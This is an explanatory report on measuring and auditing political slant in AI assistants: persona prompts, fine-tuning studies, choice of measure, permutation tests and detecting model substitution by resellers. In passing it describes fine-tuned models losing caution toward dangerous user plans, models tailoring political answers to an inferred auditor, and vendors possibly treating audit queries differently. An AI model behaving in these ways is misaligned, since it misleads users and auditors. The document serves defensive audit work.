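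A factor's share of the variation depends on how much the experimenter varies it, so these figures do not show that the choice of base model hardly matters and the prompt decides almost everything. Suppose two models always differ by 4 points on a 100-point scale. If three forceful prompts push both models to around 10, 50 and 90, the prompts account for 99.6% of the variation. If three mild prompts leave them around 49, 50 and 51, the prompts account for only 14%, and the same 4-point difference between the models accounts for the other 86%.

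Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the persona's share of the variation is high "partly by construction", because they chose personas to span the political range. They contrast their result with another 2026 audit, in which Sakhawat and colleagues kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questions. In that audit, the model's identity explained more than 90% of the variation. The two results are compatible, because keeping the persona fixed left the differences between models as the main source of variation.

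The 88% figure is a poor guide to how much the Courier's prompt matters, because asking for short answers based on the paper's own reporting is very different from telling a model to be a hardline authoritarian. In the audit, none of the seven models kept its position when a system prompt told it to take another. If some had refused or stayed neutral, the models would have differed more from one another. In a check on DeepSeek, the radical personas moved the answers by an average of 38 points and a neutral persona of the same length moved them by about 4, so the length of the prompts did not cause the shift.

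Under radical personas, the seven models changed their answers to much the same questions. The average correlation between two models' patterns of change was between 0.66 and 0.81, depending on the direction. Under moderate personas it was only 0.34 to 0.46. A mild political cue, which a deployer may write without meaning to, therefore tends to affect different questions in different models. A prompt tested on one base model needs testing again when the provider replaces that model.

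Prompts also moved answers on matters they did not mention. A smaller trial used four personas that each took a position on economics and government power but not on tradition. The models' scores for tradition and progress still varied by 32 to 62 points across the four personas. Models may have learned that certain views go together, although the quiz's statements may also mix these subjects.

Whether models seem easier to push left or right depends on whether an auditor measures how far they move or how close they get to the extreme. The strongest right-wing economic persona moved the models by 52 points on average, and the strongest left-wing one by 38. Six of the seven models started on the left, so they had further to move right. But they ended up closer to the left-wing extreme (8 points away) than to the right-wing one (11 points away). Stronger wording did not always have a stronger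 effect. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing answers on economics under the radical left persona than under the middle one, so an auditor cannot assume that the most extreme prompt will push a model as far as it can go.

All these figures come from forced choices, in which the models had to pick one of five labels and could not explain or qualify their choice. Without a persona, they chose "neutral" 38% of the time, ranging from 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 82% for Qwen3.6 Max Preview. If a persona changes "neutral" to "agree", the score counts that as movement, although in a written answer the same model might have given arguments on both sides with or without the persona.

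### Fine-tuning for a slant on purpose

A deployer can delete a sentence from a prompt and see what changes, but can't do the same with fine-tuning. Until recently, it was also unclear how well fine-tuning could instil a political position. In the 2023 writing experiment, Jakesch and colleagues gave up on fine-tuning because it did not reliably produce the intended opinion.

In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on either right-wing or left-wing material. The material came from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and from Democratic-leaning forums on Reddit. A larger model filtered the posts and wrote an instruction to go with each one, which gave about 9,000 right-wing and 11,000 left-wing examples. The researchers updated only a small set of added weights, on a single graphics processor. GPT-4 rated the models'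 answers to questions such as what they thought of Donald Trump, and the ratings moved in the intended direction as training went on. Training on raw posts without instructions had worked poorly.

*How Susceptible Are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen and colleagues, also 2024) found that models trained on openly political content shifted on other topics too. Both studies were concerned with manipulation, in which someone wants a partisan model and collects partisan text, whereas the Courier's engineers want short sentences and local spelling.

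### What 200 economics answers did to other topics

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested data that a deployer might use in good faith. Claude Opus 4 answered 200 technical questions about economics, such as what determines the best tax base for raising revenue. It answered each question three times, once from a market-oriented school of economics, once from a school that stresses market failure and inequality, and once as a balanced textbook would. On the tax question, the first answer favours taxing consumption at low rates and the second favours taxing capital and wealth. The instructions banned mention of political parties, politicians and culture-war topics, and all the answers are dry and defensible. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, and all the sets passed OpenAI's automatic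 screening of fine-tuning data.

They then asked the trained models about other things, including criminal justice, medicine, education and personal relationships. A judge, itself a copy of GPT-4.1, gave each answer a lean score from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a question *p*, the shift is a subtraction:

Δ(*p*) = mean score of the fine-tuned model on *p* − mean score of the original model on *p*

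Each mean covers several answers to the same question. A category's shift is the average Δ over its questions, and a negative shift is a move to the right. Graham and colleagues define the breadth of the effect as the range of unrelated categories in which the shift is too large to be due to chance.

Averaged over ten such categories, training on the market-oriented answers shifted GPT-4.1 by −0.186, and training on the left-leaning ones shifted it by +0.168. (In the same paper's breakdown by category, both shifts are nearer 0.20 in size.) The original model averaged about 0.58, so the trained models ended up at roughly 0.39 and 0.75. All ten categories moved in the expected direction in both models, with criminal justice moving furthest to the right. Even answers about shopping and food shifted by 0.11 to 0.18. Answers about jigsaw puzzles and similar pastimes, included as a control, moved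 by 0.05 or less.

More ordinary business data had nearly as large an effect. Sixty-two questions about pricing, forecasting and investment, answered from the two economic perspectives, produced about three-quarters of the shift. Fifty answers to questions about managing staff produced +0.152, or 90% of the shift from the left-leaning economics data. One answer, to a manager considering requiring five days a week in the office, warns that such rules burden carers and disabled employees, as many human resources consultants would. The researchers wrote the set to consistently explain individual problems in structural terms, and they had no neutral set on the same topics for comparison. The figure therefore shows what a consistently progressive staff handbook could do, and it does not apply to staff handbooks in general.

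Graham and colleagues also trained models on questions and answers published by American think tanks, to check that the effect did not depend on machine-written text. The average shift was −0.07 with 147 examples from conservative and libertarian organisations, and +0.11 with 92 from left-leaning ones. This is weaker evidence that the effect is broad, because the material is openly political and covers several subjects. The Courier's leading articles against rent control are also openly political, so this result may be the fairer guide to the effect of training on them.

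Real text from ordinary users has had a similar effect on a much smaller model. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance. GPT-4o had classed 70% of them as right-leaning and the rest as neutral. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B on these posts raised its probability of giving right-leaning answers from 0.336 to 0.473 on questions about subjects such as immigration and gun control. The training also made its financial advice worse, which suggests that the posts were poor training data.

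### Why the effect spreads, and how far to trust the extremes

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues offer an explanation for the spread. A language model has learned to write like many kinds of people, and a question makes some of them more likely than others. The probability of an answer can then be written as a sum over these personas:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, persona) × P(persona | question)

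If every training example sounds like the same free-market economist, fine-tuning can make the model more likely to answer all questions in that persona, including those about prisons or parenting, because nothing in the examples limits the persona to economics.

One of Graham and colleagues' music datasets fits this account. They trained a model on answers by a snobbish lover of classical music, a character who is not clearly left-wing or right-wing. The model leaned right on relationships and left on the environment. By contrast, training on 100 short answers expressing a preference for country music over hip-hop moved the model to the right in all ten categories, by about 0.22 on average, a larger shift than the economics data produced. Still, Graham and colleagues treat the cause as an open question.

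The paper's most alarming results come from 170 leading questions, half intended to draw out hard-right views and half hard-left ones. The judge rated how extreme each reply was, from 0 to 1. The original model scored about 0.1 on both sets. The model trained on market economics scored 0.28 on the hard-right set and repeated claims from race science. But it also scored 0.31 on the hard-left set, close to the 0.37 scored by the model trained on left-leaning economics. A free-market persona would not explain the hard-left score, so fine-tuning probably also weakened the model's general resistance to leading questions, a side effect that earlier researchers have found with many kinds of training data. The judge was also told to rate giving "both sides" of a bigoted claim as partly extreme, which would raise the score of a model that had only learned an even-handed academic tone.

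Changing only the tone of training data can do harm. In a separate test, Graham and colleagues rewrote 100 accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine, keeping them factually correct, and trained a model on them. They then described dangerous plans to the model, such as giving up a necessary medical treatment. Its score fell from 0.74 to 0.58, on a scale where 1 means the model fully resists the user's plan. The Courier's engineers would also call their project a matter of style, and they would check style least because the articles can change the model's answers without containing anything false.

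### A few examples as a preview

Graham and colleagues also wanted to know whether a deployer could see these shifts coming without training anything. They gave the original GPT-4.1 a system prompt with five questions and answers from a training set and told it to continue in the same style and with the same values on all topics. Showing a model a few examples in this way is called few-shot prompting. They repeated it with five different random selections of examples and compared the average shift with the shift from fine-tuning. They call the difference amplification:

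amplification = shift after fine-tuning − shift after few-shot prompting

On new questions about economics, the market-oriented examples alone moved the model by −0.21, most of the −0.26 that fine-tuning produced. On other topics, five left-leaning examples moved the model by about +0.15 on average across ten categories, compared with +0.20 for fine-tuning, while five market-oriented examples moved it by about −0.01, compared with −0.20 for fine-tuning. On criminal justice, which fine-tuning moved furthest to the right, these examples moved the model slightly to the left.

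Graham and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting as an inexpensive preview of the direction that fine-tuning will take, but their results support a narrower use. When the examples moved the model on a topic, fine-tuning on the economics data usually moved it further the same way, so a shift in the preview is a good reason to pause and inspect the data. A preview that shows no shift should not reassure anyone, because it would have missed nearly the whole effect of the market-oriented data. For the classical music data, the preview pointed slightly the wrong way.

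The preview also does not show the loss of caution. Researchers have known since 2025 that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. When Graham and colleagues instead put examples of insecure code in a prompt, the model behaved normally on other questions. Fine-tuning can override the model's safety training, which a prompt leaves in place.

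### Diluting the data

If uniform examples teach a persona, adding varied ones should weaken it. Graham and colleagues mixed each set of 200 economics answers with 200 ordinary replies about programming, productivity and practical tasks, and trained again. The shift from the market-oriented data shrank from about −0.20 to −0.02 and stayed significant in two of the ten categories. The shift from the left-leaning data halved to +0.10 and stayed significant in all ten.

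The researchers suspect that the difference arises because the original GPT-4.1 already leans left, so the generic answers it wrote counteract a shift to the right more than a shift to the left. For a deployer, dilution could therefore remove one slant but leave the opposite one, and its success with one dataset is weak evidence that it will work with another. Nobody has yet reported how well larger proportions of generic data would work, or whether they would weaken the house style the deployer wanted.

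Gilligan-Lee and colleagues changed the training method instead of the data. They first fine-tuned the model as usual and found the single strongest pattern in how its weights had changed, assuming that a trait shared by every example changes the weights more uniformly than a varied task does. They then discarded that model and started training again, subtracting from each update the part that followed this pattern. On the Reddit finance posts, the probability of a right-leaning answer rose to 0.397, compared with 0.473 after ordinary fine-tuning, and the financial advice was slightly better. Nobody has to identify the slant in advance, but the method requires control over each training step, which a company that fine-tunes through a provider's API normally lacks.

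### A study that found no difference

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reaches a conclusion that seems to contradict the findings above. The researchers fine-tuned each of four small open models on eight datasets. Four of the datasets were political, such as news articles and conversations with voters. The other four covered the same kinds of task without politics: film reviews, general conversation, mathematics problems and summaries of scientific papers. The researchers then gave every model the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement online questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale, each from −10 to +10. They varied the wording of the request and the settings that control the randomness of the output, and collected 2,693 completed tests.

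The wording of the request and fine-tuning both affected the scores, while the random settings hardly did. Fine-tuning on political data changed the scores no more often than fine-tuning on neutral data. Mistral's scores shifted significantly on both scales in every task with both kinds of data. The researchers concluded that the political content of the data did not change the effect of fine-tuning.

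That conclusion rests on counting how often a trained model differed significantly from the original, which ignores the direction of the change. In the conversation task, the neutral and the political data moved Llama 3 in opposite directions on the social scale and left the two versions 2.25 points apart, yet each counts as one significant change. Kamal and colleagues also compared the neutral and political versions directly. On the social scale, the two differed at the 1% level in 12 of the 15 comparisons listed. Their own data therefore show that the content of the training data matters.

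The datasets also differed in kind. Graham and colleagues kept the questions fixed and varied the stance of the answers. Kamal and colleagues compared political subjects with other subjects. Their political news articles came from left, right and centre and did not consistently favour any side, so the experiment could not test the effect of a slant. If a model learns a persona from text with a uniform stance, a mixed collection of political articles should have no predictable effect on its lean, while staff-management advice with a uniform stance could have a large one.

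One of its findings holds despite these objections. Training on neutral data changed the scores, sometimes by a large amount. Training on summaries of scientific papers shifted Mistral's economic score by 4.28 points, nearly twice as much as training on summaries of political news did. Kamal and colleagues consider it absurd to read this as a change in political views, since people do not revise their opinions after reading mathematical formulae. They take the shift as evidence that the test does not measure political bias in models. It could also mean that the training changed how readily the model agrees with statements of any kind.

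### What the measures disagree about

Graham and colleagues also tested their economics models with the Political Compass Test and several other measures, so readers can see how much the choice of measure affects the result. In the table, "right", "balanced" and "left" refer to the three sets of 200 economics answers.

| Measure | Original model | Right | Balanced | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's lean score, average shift (minus is right) | 0 | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
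| Choice between two answers, share of left-leaning picks | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| OpinionsQA, closeness to Democrats minus closeness to Republicans | +0.047 | +0.008 | +0.034 | +0.072 |
| Political Compass, economic scale (−10 is left) | −8.38 | −4.00 | −3.50 | −10.00 |
| Judge's lean score, average shift in Gemma-3 12B | 0 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.09 |

On the Political Compass, the balanced data moved GPT-4.1 further to the right than the right-leaning data did. The model trained on left-leaning data reached the end of the scale after moving 1.62 points, so the test could not have shown a larger shift. An auditor who used only this test would conclude that slanted and balanced data have similar effects and that the effect of left-leaning data is small. A similar problem probably contributed to the result Kamal and colleagues reported.

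The Political Compass test also has older problems. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, an often-cited 2024 critique, found that models changed their answers when researchers forced them to choose an option, and changed them again after slight rewording. The company behind the test does not publish its scoring formula. The format is also different from normal use, since a reader who asks the Courier about rents wants a paragraph, and what a model writes may differ considerably from the boxes it ticks. The test can still detect that a model has changed, but it is a poor guide to how much or to what readers would see.

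The alternatives, AI judges and forced-choice questions, also have faults. Four judges from different model families agreed on the direction of nearly all the shifts, but not on their size. GPT-4o scored the left-leaning shift as larger, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored the right-leaning one as larger. Forced-choice questions need no judge, but the order of the options affects the answers. The model trained on market economics changed its majority choice on 40% of the questions when the researchers swapped the options. They had originally always listed the right-leaning option first, which overstated the model's shift (0.38 instead of 0.27).

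OpinionsQA also uses no judge. It takes 1,506 questions from American surveys by the Pew Research Center and compares the model's probability for each answer with the share of people who gave it. The average shifts look tiny, at −0.039 and +0.025, partly because they include subjects that showed no shift. The left- and right-trained models scored the same on questions about automation but differed by 0.24 on gun policy in 2020.

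After training on the market-oriented data, GPT-4.1's survey answers were as close to Democrats' as before and closer to Republicans', so they matched those of the American public as a whole slightly better. Although the data had introduced a slant by another measure, it reduced the model's slant relative to public opinion.

The interpretation of the balanced-data result also depends on the baseline. Fine-tuning on this data shifted GPT-4.1's score by −0.05, from about 0.58 to 0.53, closer to the judge's midpoint of 0.5. This is a drift to the right relative to the original model, but a move toward neutrality relative to the midpoint. A deployer that carefully balances its training data can still expect the model's answers to shift, and will have to decide which baseline to use.

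The size of a shift measured in one model may not hold for another. The same economics data shifted Gemma-3, an open model from Google, between a fifth and a half as much as it shifted GPT-4.1, and the balanced data moved Gemma further right than the right-leaning data did. Gemma is smaller, and the researchers trained it with different settings. More training produced larger shifts, so the settings may explain part of the gap. The researchers also trained each model only once on each dataset, so the margins of error cover the choice of test questions but not random variation between training runs.

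### What to test before release

A deployer like the Courier can run most of these tests itself, starting with the few-shot preview. Its engineers could put five question-and-answer pairs from the archive into a prompt, ask about policing, schools and holidays, and repeat this with several selections of articles. If the answers change, the engineers should look for what the examples have in common besides style.

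If the answers don't change, the engineers need to train a model and test it. Training on a small dataset takes little compute. Each of Graham and colleagues' training runs on 200 economics answers processed about 183,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far less text than it took to evaluate the models. The engineers could also train a second version on articles of the same length and style that take no position, such as match reports and weather stories. Comparing the two versions would show what the opinions in the archive contribute, and comparing the second version with the original model would show what fine-tuning changes even without those opinions. Kamal and colleagues' neutral datasets are most instructive for this last comparison.

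The test questions should go well beyond rents, the subject of the training data. The deployer may have wanted a shift on that subject, and its staff will be watching for it. The unexpected shifts in these experiments occurred in criminal justice, health and family life, which nobody testing a finance assistant would think to include. Including questions without political content, like the one about jigsaw puzzles, helps to separate a political shift from a general change in how the model writes. The set should also include some leading questions and some messages from users with dangerous plans, since average lean scores would not reveal a loss of caution.

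The engineers should ask for answers in the form that readers will get, which for the Courier means free text under 100 words, and have at least two judges from different companies score them. If they add forced choices as a check, they should present each pair of options in both orders. They must keep the system prompt in place during the test, because testing the model and the prompt separately could miss their combined effect. In two of the four models that Kamal and colleagues trained, the effect of fine-tuning depended on the wording of the prompt. If the product stores facts about its readers, the engineers should also run the same questions with one of those facts in the system prompt, with it in the reader's message, and without it.

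All these comparisons require the original model's answers. Graham and colleagues used a date-stamped version of GPT-4.1, and they note that their results can be reproduced only while OpenAI keeps it available. The Courier should record the original model's answers before it changes anything. Once the provider withdraws that model, neither the newspaper nor later investigators can ask it the questions again, and an outsider will have to rely on statistical tests of the product's answers alone.

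## Statistical tests that need only a product's answers

Suppose an outside auditor saves the Courier assistant's answers about housing in January and asks it the same questions again in March. Some of the wording will differ even if nobody has changed the product. A statistical test can estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between the two batches. The auditor can run this test without the newspaper's help.

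### The permutation test, step by step

Levin and colleagues published the test in 2025 to check whether somebody had copied a company's secret system prompt. Kröger and Barkett adapted it to ideology in *Don't Change My View* (2025). They treat a product's first answers as the reference and test whether its later answers to the same questions could have come from the same source.

The auditor first chooses a topic and writes a few open questions about it. Kröger and Barkett had GPT-4o write five per topic, including one on whether religious traditions should influence national laws or public education. For housing, the auditor might ask about rent caps, second homes and social housing. The assistant then answers each question several times on each date. With five questions and 20 answers to each, the auditor has 100 answers from January and 100 from March.

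A separate program, called an embedding model, turns each answer into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The auditor averages the January lists to get μ₁ and the March lists to get μ₂, and compares the two averages by their cosine similarity:

s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (|μ₁| |μ₂|)

The result is 1 if the averages point in exactly the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. A result of 0.96, for example, means little by itself, because nobody knows in advance how similar two batches from an unchanged assistant would be.

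To check whether a similarity of 0.96 is lower than chance would explain, the auditor shuffles the answers. For each question, the auditor pools the 40 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 20, and recomputes the averages and their similarity. A computer repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If nothing changed between January and March, the dates make no difference, and the real split should look like any of the random ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a similarity of 0.96 or lower. If 12 of the 1,000 do, *p* is 0.012, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the auditor reports a change.

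The auditor shuffles answers only within each question, because answers about second homes differ from answers about rent caps whatever the date. If the auditor instead split all 200 answers at random into two groups, one group might get more of the rent-cap answers, and that imbalance could hide a real difference between the dates.

### Results on planted changes

Kröger and Barkett introduced the changes themselves. They collected one batch of answers under a neutral system prompt and another under a biased one. They also included control pairs in which the two prompts were identical. The religious prompts assigned the model one of 20 outlooks, such as that of a Christian who believes in the truth of the Bible. The political prompts made it sympathetic to a controversy or conspiracy theory, such as the claim that Barack Obama planted a spy in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and told it not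 to state this openly. The questions in the political experiment covered general matters such as economic inequality and national identity, and never mentioned the theories.

| Planted change | Model | Changed pairs detected | Identical pairs wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 95% |
| Religious | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 95% |
| Religious | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 98% |
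| Political | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 | 100% |
| Political | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 99% |
| Political | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 98% |
| Grok 4's published prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 | 100% |

The test missed fewer of the political prompts than the religious ones, even though the political prompts told the model to be discreet. This is perhaps because some religious outlooks, such as agnosticism, are close to how a model answers anyway. Overall, the test wrongly flagged 5 of 196 identical pairs (2.6%), which is within the 5% its threshold allows.

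The last row uses a long prompt from a real product, Grok 4, whose system prompt xAI publishes. Kröger and Barkett rewrote parts of that prompt to favour a conservative Christian worldview. They could not use the altered prompt behind a real incident with Grok in 2025 because xAI never released it. All 50 comparisons involve their single rewrite, which inserts phrases such as "biblical values" in several places. The perfect score shows that the test reliably detects this one heavy-handed edit, but it is weak evidence that the test would detect lighter ones.

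A more serious weakness is that the controls used two identical prompts, so they didn't check whether a harmless edit would raise an alarm. Levin and colleagues had found that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable shift. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well the test distinguishes a changed prompt from an unchanged one. If the Courier corrected a spelling mistake in its prompt or raised the word limit from 100 to 120, the auditor might get the same alarm as for an instruction to oppose rent caps.

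Kröger and Barkett also changed only the system prompts. They did not test fine-tuning, new retrieved sources or a different base model, all of which could alter the Courier's answers. And a *p* above the threshold does not show that nothing changed, because a mild slant may take more answers to detect than the auditor collected.

### Twelve topics, every week

A single comparison gives a false alarm at most one time in twenty, but monitoring requires many comparisons. An auditor who tests 12 topics weekly for a year runs 624 tests (12 × 52) and would get about 31 false alarms (624 × 0.05) even if the assistant never changed. If the tests were independent, 46% of weeks would have at least one false alarm, and the Courier's editor would soon start ignoring the auditor's warnings.

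The tests will not be independent if they all use January's answers as the baseline. If January's answers on one topic happen to be unrepresentative, every later batch will look different from them, and the resulting run of false alarms will look just like a lasting change. Collecting a larger baseline reduces this risk.

The simplest way to correct for running 624 tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests: 0.05 / 624 is about 0.00008. This keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year at 5% or less, but it requires more shuffles. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.001, and a count of zero shows only that the true value is small. The auditor needs about 12,500 shuffles for one shuffle to be a share of 0.00008. Running them takes little computation because each shuffle reuses answers the auditor already has.

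The test also needs enough answers to make that many different shuffles possible. With five questions, two answers per question on each date allow only 6⁵ = 7,776 different shuffles, while three allow 3.2 million.

The main drawback of the correction is lower sensitivity. By the standard formula for comparing two averages, an auditor who lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.00008 needs about three times as many answers to keep the same chance of detecting a given change. An auditor can use fewer answers by keeping the 5% threshold and repeating the test with fresh answers after each alarm. If only repeated alarms count, the auditor should expect an average of between one and two false alarms a year (624 × 0.05 × 0.05), provided that the baseline is large enough that chance error in it doesn't trigger both the first alarm and the repeat.

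Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated a month of daily monitoring in which nothing changed and measured the false alarms. One index common in industry raised an alarm on all 30 days with daily batches of 50 records, and on fewer than two days with batches of 200. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms but causes more changes to be missed, although the paper's detailed counts for batches of up to 200 records are the same with and without it. The data were a table of personal incomes, so these rates do not carry over to an assistant's answers. An auditor can measure the false-alarm rate for the Courier's assistant by collecting several batches of its answers on the same day and testing them against one another.

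Another option is to treat the year as one long test. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as a running score that the auditor updates with each new batch. The alarm sounds at the first time *t* when the score *W* exceeds a limit *b*:

τ = the first *t* at which *W*ₜ > *b*

The auditor sets the limit *b* so that false alarms stay rare over the whole period. A higher limit means fewer false alarms but a longer delay before the auditor notices a real change. A running score suits a slant that develops gradually over several months, since many small differences can add up to an alarm even when no single week would cause one.

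### Which model is answering?

If the Courier buys its model through a reseller, also called a relay, the reseller may have switched models without telling the newspaper. An auditor who confirms a change therefore can't conclude from that alone that the newspaper is to blame.

Resellers sometimes deliver a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes one that charged the official price for GPT-5 but returned answers matching those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. According to Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, providers may substitute models because smaller or quantized ones cost less to run, or because a service under heavy load needs to redirect requests to whichever variant is available.

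Asking a model for its name doesn't work, because a system prompt can tell it to give a different one. Cai and colleagues also tried to recognise models by their style. Earlier classifiers had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models of the same family with about 80%. When Cai and colleagues tried to tell a model from its quantized version, accuracy fell to around 50%, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores hardly helped either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a widely used test of general knowledge, and its quantized version scored 77.8%.

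The probabilities that a model assigns to each word are more informative than the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used them to monitor 189 commercial connections hourly for over four months, and flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. However, many providers do not disclose these probabilities. An auditor who uses them to verify a model's identity also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Cai and colleagues found that the same weights give slightly different values on different hardware, and concluded that no software method worked reliably against a determined provider.

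In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) have since made the test cheap for cases where the substitute is a different model. They ask a model to pick at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models don't pick evenly, and each has its own favourites. They put five such questions to a trusted source of the advertised model, 1,000 times each, and recorded how often it chose each option. They then put each question to the reseller 50 times and compared the frequencies with a chi-squared test, which measures how far observed counts depart from expected ones.

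This gives five p-values, which the researchers combine into one:

T = ⅕ Σ tan[π(0.5 − *p*ⱼ)], and combined *p* = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

The formula lets one informative question outweigh several uninformative ones. If one question has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have p-values of 0.5, the combined value is 0.005, which is well below the threshold.

Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 current models for another, and on average the evidence of substitution was strong for every pair. For the four models whose costs they analysed, a test of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. In simulations with ten answers per question, the method identified the right substitute 99.9% of the time when choosing from a list that included it. The pairs did not include quantized versions of the same model, on which the earlier style classifiers had failed. Like every test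 based only on outputs, this one may fail if the seller recognises an auditor's questions and treats them differently from ordinary traffic.

An honest reseller can fail this test too. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only its instructions or settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. DeepSeek's model failed almost every time when a prompt asked for lower-case or direct answers. GPT-6 Sol failed every time after larger changes, including a neutral persona or a long neutral context. The Courier's prompt, which tells the model to answer as the newspaper's assistant, could easily cause a failure too.

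The newspaper should therefore run the test on the bare connection, without its own prompt and with the same settings as the trusted source. A pass makes it unlikely that the reseller has swapped in a different model. A failure means that something has changed before the text reaches the Courier, but the newspaper cannot tell from the result whether the model is different or the reseller has added a prompt. An outsider with access only to the finished product cannot separate the Courier's instructions from the reseller's in this way.

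Many current models let customers pay for more reasoning before the answer. A reseller can provide the right model but quietly lower or raise the amount of reasoning. In *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) send the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the paid level and once at a lower one. If the reseller treats both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be the better one.

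In Zhang and colleagues' test, the auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and, for each pair of requests, bets part of it that the paid answer will be better. If the reseller has lowered the paid level of reasoning, these bets have no expected profit, so a large gain is good evidence that the reseller delivers what it sold. The chance of wrongly certifying a reseller that cheats stays below 5% no matter when the auditor stops, and for some models seven pairs of requests were enough. Six of seven commercial relays failed on at least one model. Zhang and colleagues did not examine whether the level of reasoning affects political answers, but a clean comparison requires the baseline and the product to use the same level.

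### A difference without a direction or a cause

Suppose the Courier's connection passes and the permutation test still finds that answers about housing have changed. The cosine similarity would fall in the same way whether the assistant had become more hostile to rent caps, become more supportive of them, or only started using more bullet points. To find the direction, the auditor needs to score the lean of the saved answers and the new ones. This takes longer, so the auditor can use the permutation test first to select which topics to score.

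Both batches must come from the same questions, asked in the same way. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that models adapt their political answers to who seems to be asking. A model that looked progressive under a standard audit prompt gave recognisably conservative answers when it inferred a conservative user. If the March questions sound more like a landlord wrote them than the January questions did, the auditor may measure a change in the questions rather than in the product.

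Finding the cause is harder, and Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves that outputs alone cannot settle it in general. Suppose that a base model opens its answer on rent caps with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time, while readers of the product see 30% and 70%. A filter between the model and the reader could have produced this by multiplying the first probability by 0.5 and the second by 1.75. But a retrained model with no filter could have exactly the same probabilities. More generally, let P(*w*) be the base model's probability for a word *w* and Q(*w*) the probability in the finished product. A filter can turn P into Q by adding this amount to the model's score for each word:

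log [Q(*w*) / P(*w*)]

Filtering a base model's output can reproduce any probability distribution Q, as long as the base model gives some probability to every word that Q requires. Asking more questions therefore can't distinguish a filtered model from a retrained one with the same probabilities.

The proof concerns what is possible, and Camargo offers no evidence that any major provider runs a hidden political filter. Camargo also notes that open weights, documentation or word probabilities can narrow the possibilities. The pattern of a change can narrow them too. If the answers shifted on rents but not on recipes or football, something connected with housing is a more likely explanation than a general update of the model. That is only a clue, though, since several layers could still be responsible.

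### Four versions of one assistant

Someone who can switch the fine-tuning and the system prompt on and off can test their effects directly instead of looking for clues. The smallest useful experiment compares four versions of the assistant, pairing the original and fine-tuned models with both a neutral prompt and the product's own. All four answer the same questions, and judges who do not know which version wrote an answer score its lean. In this invented example, zero is the original model's position with a neutral prompt, and higher scores are more hostile to rent caps.

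| | Neutral prompt | Courier's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The prompt alone adds 0.4 and fine-tuning alone adds 0.3. Together they would add 0.7 if each had the same effect with or without the other. The finished product scores 1.1, so 0.4 belongs to neither change alone:

1.1 − 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.0 = 0.4

Statisticians call this remainder an interaction. It could arise if the prompt instructs the assistant to rely on the newspaper's reporting and the model has learned the newspaper's opinions from fine-tuning. The base model would follow the instruction but lack information about those opinions, while the fine-tuned model would have that information but be less likely to use it without the prompt.

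Blame is hard to divide when the prompt and the fine-tuning interact. If the Courier removes its prompt from the finished product, the score falls by 0.8, from 1.1 to 0.3. If it keeps the prompt but goes back to the base model, the score falls by 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.5, more than the whole lean of 1.1. A contractor who did the fine-tuning could truthfully say that it adds only 0.3 to the base model, and the editor who wrote the prompt could reply that the lean would be 0.7 smaller without the fine-tuning. The Shapley value, a convention from game theory, averages each change's effect over both orders in which the changes can be made. It assigns 0.6 to the prompt and 0.5 to fine-tuning, splitting the interaction equally. The table is more useful for deciding what to repair, because it shows what readers would get after each possible repair.

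The interaction is also the least precise number in the experiment, because it combines the errors of all four averages. If each average has a standard error of 0.1, the interaction's standard error is 0.2, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.79. Halving that interval requires four times as many answers.

Several details can spoil the comparison. The four versions should answer during the same period, with the same settings and in random order, so that a provider's update does not affect only some of them. The neutral prompt should keep the Courier's length and format rules and drop only the instructions under suspicion, because removing the whole prompt would also remove its word limit. Retrieved articles should be either absent from all four versions or identical in all of them. Testing the archive as well requires eight versions, and adding stored memories of readers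 makes sixteen.

### Who can run the comparison, and what more access adds

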